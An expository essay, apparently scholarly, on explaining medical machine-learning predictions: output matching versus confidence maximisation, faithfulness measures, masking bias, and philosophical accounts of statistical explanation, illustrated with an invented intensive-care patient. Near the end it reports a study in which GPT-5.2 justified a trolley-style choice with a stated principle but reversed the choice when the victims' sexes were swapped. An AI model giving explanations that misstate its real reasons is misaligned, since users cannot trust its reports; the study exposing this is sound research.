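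Computing exact scores would require the value of every possible set, so SHAP-KL samples sets for each case and fits the scores by least squares. FastSHAP-KL trains a network that produces all the scores in one pass. On 2,500 retinal images, SHAP-KL's explanations took 6,348 minutes, while FastSHAP-KL's took about half a minute, after 2,918 minutes of training.

### What matching does not guarantee

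For the invented patient, the exact SHAP-KL scores are as follows.

| Finding | SHAP-KL score |
|---|---|
| High lactate | +0.38 |
| Low blood pressure | +0.28 |
| Age | +0.16 |
| Good urine output | −0.09 |
| Normal consciousness | −0.19 |
| Total | +0.54 |

The top three findings are the same set that confidence maximisation chose. The baseline risk is 11.9%, and 25 of the 32 possible sets leave the risk below 55%, so in most combinations a finding that raises the risk also brings it closer to the target. A method that meets the definition of distribution-aware can still display a one-sided set if it ranks features separately and shows the top few. Choosing the three findings together, by their joint divergence, avoids this.

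Jethani and colleagues recognise a related limit of ranking features. Suppose two features predict the outcome perfectly together but poorly on their own, while a third predicts it almost perfectly by itself. The best single feature is the third, but the best pair is the other two. No single ranking can put the third feature first and the other two in the top two places, so the k highest-ranked features are not always the best set of k features.

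They also expect a distribution-aware method to highlight "an appropriate ratio of positive and negative features" for the patient at 52%. Output matching doesn't ensure that either. For the invented patient, lactate and age alone give log-odds of 0.3 and a risk of 57.4%. No other partial set of findings comes as close to 55%, yet both findings raise the predicted risk of death. Only the baseline lowers it, and the baseline is not among the findings the doctor sees.

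A more serious problem arises for patients at average risk. Watson and colleagues prove that the SHAP-KL scores add up to the divergence between the full-input distribution and the distribution with no features known. Suppose a patient has one finding that adds 1.6 to the log-odds and another that subtracts 1.6. The full record then gives the baseline risk, so the scores add up to zero and a display with no findings matches the model's probability perfectly. Showing two findings with no effect would match it just as well as showing the two that cancel, although the doctor would certainly want to know about the two that cancel.

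Output matching protects against a display that overstates the prediction, but a set can match the output and still be uninformative. Choosing between matching sets requires a further reason.

### Tests on ECGs, retinal images and discharge notes

Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on three prediction tasks:

- detecting right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from 21,430 ten-second ECGs, of which 7.75% showed it;
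- grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-level scale from 88,702 photographs;
- predicting readmission within 30 days from 5,926 discharge summaries, balanced between patients who returned and patients who didn't.

The ECG model scored 0.997 for discrimination, the retinal model 0.947 and the readmission model 0.775, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

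The researchers first used the class-dependent methods to explain the true class. On all three data sets, many of these methods reached a higher log-likelihood with some of the features than the surrogate reached with all of them. Leakage could cause this, but so could smaller surrogate errors on partial inputs. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL help separate these causes because the second lemma rules out leakage for them. They also exceeded the full-input level twice, FastSHAP-KL on the retinal images and SHAP-KL on the notes, but by less than the class-dependent methods did. The researchers conclude that leakage explains most of the class-dependent methods' excess. This is convincing evidence that using true labels distorts a comparison, but it doesn't yet address explanations of a predicted class.

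The test that uses the predicted class is more relevant to a doctor. The table gives each method's iAUC, and values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Type | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
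| FastSHAP | class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SmoothGrad | class-dependent | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

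REAL-X selects features by minimising the same divergence, and SHAP-S is ordinary SHAP run on the surrogate. Two cells are empty because REAL-X failed to train on the notes and Grad-CAM works only with convolutional networks.

On average, the distribution-aware methods did better on the ECGs (−0.072 against −0.100) and the retinal images (−1.625 against −1.688), while the class-dependent methods did slightly better on the discharge notes (−0.623 against −0.626). Among the best individual methods, REAL-X and Grad-CAM were practically tied on the ECGs, and the confidence intervals of LIME and SHAP-KL overlapped on the notes.

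Comparing SHAP-KL with SHAP-S is fairer, since they differ only in how they value a set. SHAP-KL did clearly better on the ECGs, slightly better on the retinal images and slightly worse on the notes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday pictures in ten classes, it did much better, scoring −1.008 against −1.461. FastSHAP-KL and FastSHAP show the same pattern on the three clinical data sets, but with a large difference on the retinal images.

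The researchers attribute the mixed results to their methods not optimising iAUC directly. The theory identifies the best ranking, but choosing the top n% is a discrete step that standard gradient training can't handle, so SHAP-KL averages over all sets instead. The invented patient's SHAP-KL scores show how much can be lost in that substitution. A simpler reason may also apply to the notes, where the scores have little room to differ. Giving both outcomes a probability of 0.5 would score −0.693, and every method scores between −0.635 and −0.614.

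The retinal scores should also be read with caution. Five of the ten methods scored worse than −1.609, the score for giving each grade a probability of 20%. The test set had equal numbers of images from each grade, whereas 73.5% of the whole collection was normal, so the surrogate probably assigned too high a probability to the normal grade.

The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the researchers had proved that a distribution-aware method maximises this score. The score doesn't measure how often an explanation made the predicted class look too likely, which is the danger described in the third lemma. Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods when explanations use the true label, but write that the better choice is unclear when explanations use the predicted label. They advise plotting the inclusion curve for the model in question to check how much of its performance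 the top features retain.

### Recent methods that preserve outputs or activations

Newer image methods apply the matching idea to sets of pixels directly. SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduce, searches for a small mask that keeps a chosen output where it was. It minimises:

(output on the masked image − output on the original)² + λ · α

α limits how much of the image stays visible. A mixture of a distorted copy and a blurred copy of the image fills the rest. The output can be the probability of one class or one of the model's internal representations. Unlike Dabkowski and Gal's loss, this one penalises a probability that is too high as much as one that is too low.

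With more than two classes, SEAMS applied to a class probability is still class-dependent. In the researchers' example, the network gives a photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The ice-cream mask covers the white scoop, and the chocolate-sauce mask covers the brown sauce. The ice-cream mask only has to reproduce the 0.47, so the objective does not preserve the near tie, which a reader would most need to know about. Matching the whole distribution would require the mask to preserve both probabilities.

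Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with methods that maximise confidence. One of them, Extremal Perturbations, looks for the region of a fixed size that most strongly supports a class. With 10% of the pixels kept, the average class probability on one network was 74.2% for SEAMS, 23.7% for Extremal Perturbations and 42.8% for iGOS++, a related method. This test counts a higher probability as better, whatever probability the model gave the original image, so it shows that SEAMS finds compact evidence but not which method comes closest to the original output.

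Another result in the same work supports the concern about overstatement more directly. As the researchers revealed more pixels, the class probability under SEAMS returned to its original level once about 20% of the image was visible, then stayed flat. Under attribution methods that allow negative scores, the probability kept rising past its original level because the pixels still hidden counted against the class.

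As with the invented patient, the match depends on what fills the hidden part. With one mask for a photograph of a spaniel, the model gave the class a probability of 0.93 on a blurred background and 0.34 on a grey one.

SEAMS has had one medical test, on retinal photographs of premature infants from a hospital in Kraków. The masks followed clinically relevant features, namely the blood vessels and the border of the region without vessels. SEAMS scored 65.9 in a deletion test and SmoothGrad scored 62.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison did not include any method that maximises confidence.

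*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) matches the classifier's activations, the values inside its layers, as well as its output. For each medical image, it trains a small network to produce a mask, using a loss with several terms. One term keeps the activations on the masked image close to those on the original. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's output distributions on the two images. A third is −ln q, where q is the probability of the predicted class on the masked image. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth, and require the same diagnosis when random content replaces the background.

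The third term maximises confidence, like the one in Dabkowski and Gal's loss. Its effect is easy to calculate if we consider only this term and the divergence, with equal weights and two classes. For an original probability p, the combined loss is lowest at:

q = (p + 1) / 2

For a patient at 55%, the preferred evidence would give 77.5%. In the reported results, average confidence also rose from 85% on the original images to 96% on the explanations for breast tissue slides, and from 75% to 93% for skin lesions. Suhail and colleagues present this as an improvement, but under output matching, the increases are errors of 11 and 18 percentage points. They compared Med-CAM only with Grad-CAM, by looking at heat maps of skin lesions, so they did not test matching against maximisation.

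The same combination of terms appears in Med-CAM's forerunner, *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025). Matching activations is more ambitious than matching probabilities. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which uses the same activation loss, claims that the explanation then follows "the same internal computation trajectory as the original input". But the loss compares only the resulting activations, so if two hidden findings cancelled each other before the compared layers, the match would be perfect even though the model had used both.

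## The case for describing how the model reached its output

A set of findings can reproduce a model's 55% risk estimate without showing why the model gave it. Advocates of process faithfulness therefore want an explanation to describe which inputs the model used, whether each one raised or lowered the risk, and how the model combined them.

### The same number from different calculations

Lactate and age match the invented patient's 55% risk more closely than any other partial set of findings. If the doctor has time for only two findings, output matching therefore selects them over lactate and low blood pressure, which make the two largest contributions but give 0.690. Lactate and age match closely only because the contributions of the three hidden findings, +1.2, −0.9 and −0.4, nearly cancel. As a result, the doctor doesn't see low blood pressure, the second-strongest factor in the prediction.

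A second invented model, which ignores blood pressure and consciousness, would produce the same display.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| High lactate | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Low blood pressure | +1.2 | 0 |
| Age | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Normal consciousness | −0.9 | 0 |
| Good urine output | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Risk on the full record | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Risk with only lactate and age visible | 0.574 | 0.574 |
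| Risk with lactate and age hidden | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Risk with only blood pressure hidden | 0.269 | 0.550 |

Output matching picks lactate and age for both models, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of that pair are also identical. But if treatment restored the patient's blood pressure, so that it no longer contributed, the first model's predicted risk would fall to 26.9% while the second model's would stay at 55%. A doctor shown only lactate and age couldn't tell which to expect.

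Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, give a similar example with images. If every picture in a data set consists of two identical copies side by side, one classifier can rely on the left copy alone and another on the right, with equal accuracy. They call this an extreme case and think equally good classifiers are unlikely to use completely separate pixels in ordinary images. To address the problem, they train masks against many classifiers at once, so that a mask covers everything that could influence a diagnosis. A radiologist may find such a mask useful, but it does not describe any particular model.

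In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, a framework for biomedical research, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) point out that a network could distinguish zebras from salmon by their stripes and gills or by the savannah and river behind them. The label alone doesn't show which rationale the network learned.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and degrees

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual starting point for this view. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, and warn that the worst case may be a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

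Useful explanations can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting never reflects what the model used. They therefore advise against testing faithfulness by how well users perform, what people think of an explanation, or how well it matches correct answers that people provided. By that standard, the comparison described earlier, which scored masks by how well they located objects people had outlined, measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

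Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Each assumption is questionable. The doubled pictures are a counterexample to the first, because two classifiers can agree on every picture in the data set while using different halves of each picture. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on the third, which fails whenever one finding changes the meaning of another. Jacovi and Goldberg say they don't necessarily endorse the third assumption.

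They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model's reasoning, so a critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the reasoning. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. The proposal is sensible, but they leave the measure to future research, so a hospital can't yet use it to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

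### Measuring consistency across patients

Dasgupta and colleagues offer two graded measures. Let f(x) be the model's predicted class for a patient x, e(x) the explanation for that patient, and x′ another patient drawn at random from the same population:

consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is also true of x′ )

Consistency measures whether patients who receive the same explanation also receive the same prediction. Sufficiency makes the same comparison among all patients whom the explanation fits, including those whose predictions the method would explain differently. Averaging either measure over the population gives a score for the whole method.

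In the first invented model, a second patient might match the first in everything except blood pressure, which is normal and contributes nothing. The explanation "high lactate and this age" is true of both patients, but the model gives the second a 26.9% risk and predicts survival. Under the sufficiency criterion, the second patient counts against the explanation, even though the explanation reproduced the first patient's probability almost exactly.

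Dasgupta and colleagues tested four ways of highlighting words in movie reviews, using a linear model whose workings they knew. Highlighting the word with the largest coefficient scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. Anchors scored 0.54 and 0.61, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. Highlighting the whole review has true values of 1 by definition, but it scored zero on both measures because the estimates depend on explanations recurring and no two reviews were the same.

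This is a serious limitation for intensive care, where two patients will rarely share the same hours of measurements and the same sentences. Grouping similar explanations helps. On census records, the best of five groupings raised SHAP's estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95. The scores also vary between populations, so Dasgupta and colleagues advise checking faithfulness again wherever a hospital or company deploys a method.

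Consistency is still a test of outputs. An explanation that only repeated the model's probability would be perfectly consistent without showing how the model calculated it.

### Rudin's objection and the proxy-model reply

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation completely matched what the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler account must therefore depart from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, users don't know which explanations belong to the other 10%, so they can't trust any of them. Rudin instead recommends building models that people can read.

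Rudin's objection is strongest against an account of a whole model, because an account of one prediction can be much shorter and still be exact. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that a decision tree may be too large to understand as a whole while the path to a single prediction remains easy to follow. For a neural network, however, the exact account of even one prediction is a calculation far too long for a doctor to read, so the objection still applies.

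Her other argument, which is more damaging to output matching, is that two models can give nearly identical outputs from completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores of one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

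Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, reply that researchers can measure how closely an explanation follows its model. They study DR-CAML, a neural network with over six million parameters that takes a discharge summary and gives a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. For each code, they train a linear proxy to reproduce the network's output from the words in the summary, without using the correct codes.

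On unseen summaries, the proxies' outputs had a correlation of 0.794 with DR-CAML's. For linear models trained on the correct codes instead, the correlation was −0.195. The proxies also almost always ranked the codes DR-CAML assigned higher than the codes it didn't, scoring 0.995 where 0.5 is chance. They agreed much less on which codes to assign when a fixed cut-off was used, with an F1 score of 0.416 out of 1. Wood-Doughty and colleagues think this is probably because the proxies' outputs are not proper probabilities.

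They accept that no proxy is perfectly faithful and ask whether one is "faithful enough" for a given use. Before relying on a proxy for a high-stakes prediction, a user can check whether it agrees with the network on that case. This check deals well with the unknown 10%, because it identifies the cases where the outputs differ. It doesn't answer the COMPAS objection, because a proxy that matches the network's output for a patient may have reached it differently. Here the methods do differ, since the proxies add up individual words while DR-CAML weighs short phrases.

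A classifier used in place of a clinician also rated more of the proxies' explanations as plausible (65 of 99) than of DR-CAML's own (48). A hospital that chose between them by this measure would choose the proxies' explanations, which come from a different model than the one that made the predictions.

### What an output on a masked record means

Confidence maximisation and output matching both hide part of the record and assume that any change in the model's output reflects the loss of the hidden information. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how this assumption can fail. Their classifier correctly finds a tumour on a brain scan, but predicts "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible.

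They call such a systematic shift missingness bias and measure it across many cases:

missingness bias = D_KL( class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on full inputs )

If a model labels half of the full scans as tumours but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The measure compares only overall frequencies, so it can miss errors that cancel out between patients.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why unfamiliar inputs are a problem. They accept that the output on a masked input is a real fact about the trained model, since hiding the words did change its prediction. But they argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and the training data never taught it how to treat masked inputs. Its output on them therefore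 depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers used to start training.

The choice of filler affects how unfamiliar an input is. Hase and colleagues hid random words from two language models in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they blocked the model's attention to the hidden words or replaced each with a special "mask" symbol. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the symbol. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it sounds more principled.

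Training on masked inputs helped much more than any choice of filler. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training example, which improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and reduced accuracy on unmasked inputs by only 0.7 points on average.

Training the model on masked copies of its inputs also made it harder for a search to find convincing fragments. Hase and colleagues' best search procedure maximises confidence by looking for the words on which the model is most confident in its predicted class. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the ordinary model was on average 1.65 points more confident on the selected words than on the full text, while the model trained with masked copies was 14.16 points less confident. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find fragments that push confidence to an extreme.

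However, on the other four data sets in their main comparison, the model trained with masked copies was still more confident on the selected words, by between 3.5 and 20.3 points. So unfamiliar inputs can't explain all the inflation that confidence maximisation produces. Leaving out opposing evidence, as with the invented patient, is a likely cause of the rest.

Sometimes nobody can retrain the deployed model. An alternative is to train a surrogate that accepts partial inputs, as Jethani and colleagues did for their tests. Covert and colleagues show what a surrogate learns if it matches the original model as closely as possible in squared error. For visible values x_S, its output is:

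g(x_S) = average of f(x) over the records that share the values x_S

This makes the explanation reflect correlations between findings. Suppose low blood pressure often accompanies high lactate. If a surrogate of the second invented model is given only low blood pressure, it will estimate a higher risk because lactate is probably high, although the original model does not use blood pressure. The surrogate has correctly estimated the original's probable output, but a reader could conclude that the original uses blood pressure.

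Hase and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier evaluation model from Jethani and co-workers. They argue that scores from a separate model may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model that makes the predictions. The problem is greater for methods that train a new model for each subset of features because, as *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes, those predictions don't come from the original model.

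Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. They fit a linear adjustment, Wz + b, to the model's raw class scores z, so that it predicts the same class from a masked input as from the full one. On chest X-rays, this reduced missingness bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while retraining reduced it to 0.027. The correction takes little compute and seems to preserve labels well. It is less clear whether it suits output matching, because the fitting targets only the predicted class and so treats a patient given a 55% probability the same as one given 99%.

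### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

Even when the masked outputs are informative, the selected evidence may make no sense to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture that best preserved the network's confidence in its predicted class. One network classified these fragments with 92.48% accuracy, compared with 92.52% for full pictures, and its confidence was on average 3.5 points higher on the fragments. Four people shown such fragments identified 19.2% of them. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence for a class in a region that means nothing to people.

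Carter and colleagues blame the model and its training data rather than the explanation method. To support this, they trained new networks only on the fragments. These networks reached 92.49% accuracy on fragments of unseen pictures, while networks trained on random 5% samples of pixels reached only about 50%. The fragments evidently carry information about the class, although some of it may lie in which pixels the procedure selected, since that choice depended on the first network's prediction.

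If the model relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation has to show them. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers in the photographs, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. An explanation that highlighted the skin would have looked better but hidden the fault. Masking methods that favour smooth, compact regions raise the same concern, since a term like Dabkowski and Gal's smoothness term would tend to hide a real dependence on scattered pixels.

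Still, a fragment that is enough for a prediction is not necessarily what the model uses when it is given the whole picture. One network classified fragments selected with it at 94.8% accuracy, but a separately trained network of the same design classified them at only 25.8%. Training with randomly hidden pixels also made the sufficient fragments larger. Both results suggest that the smallest fragments partly reflect how one particular network happens to respond to masked pictures. The experiments are strong evidence of a fault in the models and data, but weaker evidence that any given fragment is the reason for a prediction.

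### Listing every contribution

Additive attributions list every finding, so they avoid the choice between one-sided sets and sets that match by accident. SHAP scores, for example, add up to the difference between the model's output and a constant baseline. Unlike SHAP-KL scores, they show whether each finding raises or lowers the output for the class. For the invented patient, SHAP applied to the log-odds gives the original table, with three contributions towards death, two against it and a total of 0.2. A doctor can see from the table that the evidence is mixed and how the model arrived at 55%.

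Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the sum makes SHAP perfectly consistent, because two patients with identical scores must have the same output. LIME lacks this guarantee. But a correct total doesn't ensure that the individual scores are correct. If masking replaces the patient's consciousness score with a typical one, worth −0.5, the baseline becomes −2.5 and normal consciousness contributes only −0.4. The total is still 0.2, but consciousness now appears no more important than urine output.

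SHAP scores can also divide a model's output accurately without showing how the model combined its inputs. Suppose one model has an interaction that adds 2.0 to the log-odds only when two findings occur together, and another adds 1.0 for each finding separately. For a patient with both findings and a baseline of −2.0, both models give a risk of 50%, and SHAP gives each finding +1.0 in both. If one finding disappears, the risk falls to 11.9% in the first model and 26.9% in the second.

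The list must also be short enough to read, and shortening it brings back the problem of choosing a subset. Printing the sum of the remaining contributions would help. A line reading "all other findings: −1.3" beside lactate, blood pressure and age would show the doctor that there is substantial reassuring evidence, without identifying it.

### Predicting the model on related cases

A recent test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply it to language models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question about, say, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that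 the explanation delivers:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A negative value means the explanations mislead the predictor.

The test would expose the accidental match in the invented example. A predictor given only the 55% risk, the lactate and the age would have no reason to expect a different prediction for a patient with normal blood pressure. The full list of contributions would show that the first model's prediction changes from death to survival for that patient.

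Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from health and business data. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and both came from real data sets, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that masking creates. The gain from the explanations was between 11% and 37%. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even stronger models. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own answers contain some information about the model that an outside observer lacks.

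This is better evidence of process faithfulness than a matched probability, because the explanation has to remain useful when the case changes. It is still indirect, because two models that behave alike on all the related cases would both pass even if they calculated their answers differently. The study also used written explanations and yes-or-no answers, so its figures don't apply to explanations made of selected fragments of a record or to predictions such as a 55% risk.

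Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

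## Whether an explanation must make its outcome probable

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether the facts that explain an event must make it probable. If they must, it seems natural to explain a prediction of death with the findings that point most strongly to death; otherwise, an explanation can include findings that made the outcome less likely. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) discuss medical AI and argue that neural networks are explainable, and that special accounts of explanation for them needlessly duplicate existing ones. If they are right, the older debate applies to risk predictions too, but the answer depends on which fact needs explaining.

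### Hempel's demand for high probability

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel treats an explanation as an argument that gives grounds for expecting the event. In the strictest case, general laws and particular facts logically imply the event. For example, a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts turn flames yellow.

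Many laws hold only for a certain share of cases. For these, Hempel proposed inductive-statistical explanation:

p(G, F) = r

b is F

therefore, with probability r, b is G

The first line means that the probability of G among things that are F is r, and r must be close to 1. In Hempel's example, a man recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin.

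This scheme has a difficulty because the same person belongs to many classes with different probabilities. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrates it with a patient, Jones, who has infectious mononucleosis. Since 99% of cases involve swollen lymph glands, the disease seems to explain Jones's swelling. But suppose Jones had the disease before without any swelling, and such people have a 90% chance of avoiding swelling again. The same form of argument now supports the conclusion that Jones's glands will not swell.

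Hempel's solution is the requirement of maximal specificity. If our knowledge places b in a narrower class within F, the probability of G in that class must also be r. It may differ only if the difference follows from mathematics alone, as when the narrower class is the members of F that are G, where G is certain. Once we know Jones's history, the 99% figure no longer explains anything about him. If his glands swell, Hempel has to call the swelling inexplicable.

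This requirement counts against using a one-sided selection to explain a death. Suppose the invented patient dies and the model's probabilities are correct. Lactate, blood pressure and age give a risk of 81.8%, but the record also shows normal consciousness and good urine output, which place the patient in a narrower class with a risk of 55%. Hempel required a probability that stays high when we take into account everything relevant that we know. Since 55% is hardly high, he would have no explanation of this death.

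### Paresis and the biased pennies

Paresis, a late complication of syphilis that damages the brain, is the standard counterexample to Hempel's demand that an explanation make its outcome probable. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, but most of them never do. Syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis even though it leaves paresis unlikely.

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, concludes that an explanation needs relevant facts, whether or not they make the outcome probable. A fact C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A if it changes the probability:

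P(B, given A and C) ≠ P(B, given A)

Syphilis passes this test because paresis is much more common among people with untreated syphilis than in the general population. Salmon also shows that a high probability isn't enough for an explanation. Almost all colds clear up within a week after a dose of vitamin C, but they clear up just as often without it. A man who takes birth control pills is certain not to become pregnant, but he would be just as certain without them.

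On Salmon's account, an explanation divides a broad class of cases into narrower ones in which the outcome has different probabilities, until no relevant fact can divide them further. It gives the probability in each narrower class and identifies the one the case belongs to. Such an explanation is a collection of relevant facts with the correct probability, so it doesn't have to be an argument that the event would happen.

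Salmon tests this on a game with two biased pennies, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The players use them equally often, so the overall probability of heads is 0.5. Suppose a toss lands heads and was made with the penny biased towards tails. Knowing which penny was used lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon says it still explains the result, because improbable things sometimes happen and no further fact would make this one probable. If the game also includes a fair penny and the toss used that one, the probability stays at 0.5, and he counts this as an explanation too.

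Salmon acknowledges that many people find it hard to accept that a penny's bias toward tails helps explain why it landed heads. It seems more natural to say that it landed heads despite the bias. The parallel claim about a patient who died is that normal consciousness belongs in the explanation of the death, although it lowered the risk. One can doubt that normal consciousness explains the death and still agree that leaving it out gives the wrong probability.

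The fair penny example helps with a problem that output matching doesn't solve. When two of a patient's findings cancel exactly, showing them matches the model no better than showing two that have no effect. Under Salmon's test, the cancelling findings are relevant because they still divide patients in general into groups with different risks. The other two don't, so he would exclude them from the explanation.

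### Jeffrey and Railton on chance

Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, had already argued that the explanation of a chance outcome is the same whatever the outcome, namely that the process is random and follows a particular law. He made an exception for outcomes so probable that anyone making a decision could treat them as certain, and accepted Hempel's arguments as explanations of those.

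Railton rejects this exception. If a wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black stop, the way it works explains a black result just as well as a red one. Hempel's position is even more awkward because he could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped at any particular place, although it had to stop somewhere.

Railton's own model of explanation has four steps:

1. Derive from a theory the law that anything of kind F has probability p of becoming G.
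2. State that this case is F.
3. Deduce that this case had probability p of becoming G.
4. Add whether it did become G, as a note outside the deduction.

His main example is a uranium atom that emits an alpha particle during a very short interval. Quantum theory gives the atom a tiny probability of doing so and describes how the particle can escape from the nucleus. This account, together with a note that the atom did decay, explains the event without making it likely.

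Railton requires the process to be truly random. If some unknown difference between patients decided whose glands swelled, the 99% figure would only describe past frequencies and couldn't explain any single case. Deaths in intensive care probably depend partly on facts missing from the record, so by his standard a 55% risk may not explain a death. Salmon is more lenient. He considers syphilis the best available explanation of paresis because nobody knew what distinguished the syphilis patients who would develop it, although his formal definition requires that no such distinguishing fact exist.

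### Why a large probability might still explain better

In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) accepts most of these criticisms of Hempel but still holds that an explanation must make its outcome probable. He adds that the probability must be objective, because people's expectations don't explain why a coin lands tails. This condition excludes much of what confidence maximisation does. For example, hiding the fact that a patient's consciousness is normal may change what a reader expects, but not the patient's chance of dying.

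In *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000), Strevens challenges the widespread view that the size of a probability makes no difference to the quality of an explanation. He argues that physicists who give statistical explanations have never followed this view. He attributes its popularity to too simple a picture of random processes and to the assumption that all probabilistic explanations have the same form.

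An example from physics shows why his position is attractive. Gas released into an empty room spreads, and physicists explain this by showing that nearly all possible motions of its molecules lead to spreading. An explanation that gave spreading a probability of one in a thousand would seem much worse. Salmon's own examples include a container with oxygen in one half and nitrogen in the other. Random motion is very unlikely to have separated the gases, so anyone would infer that somebody had filled the halves separately and only just opened the connection between them.

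Salmon's defenders can reply that the low probability is a reason to doubt that the explanation is true. If we knew that the gases had separated by chance, the improbable account would be the right one. The example therefore shows that probabilities help us choose between hypotheses, but it is weaker evidence that they make a true explanation better. The two issues are closely connected in the literature. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, writes that the position of Strevens and Bradford Skow relies on asking how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence if it were true.

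Even if Strevens is right, his conclusion gives little support to confidence maximisation. It would imply that a record giving a 99% risk explains a death better than a record giving 55%, but those records describe patients in different conditions. It gives no reason to leave out findings so that the patient at 55% looks like the patient at 99%, since all the findings are already known to be true.

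### The patient's death or the model's output

While the patient is still alive, there is no death to explain. Hempel distinguishes requests to explain an accepted fact from requests for reasons to believe a claim, and "Why will this patient die?" is the second kind. In a review after a death, either side of the dispute is defensible. A follower of Hempel or Strevens would look for conditions that made the death likely, while a follower of Salmon would list everything that raised or lowered its probability.

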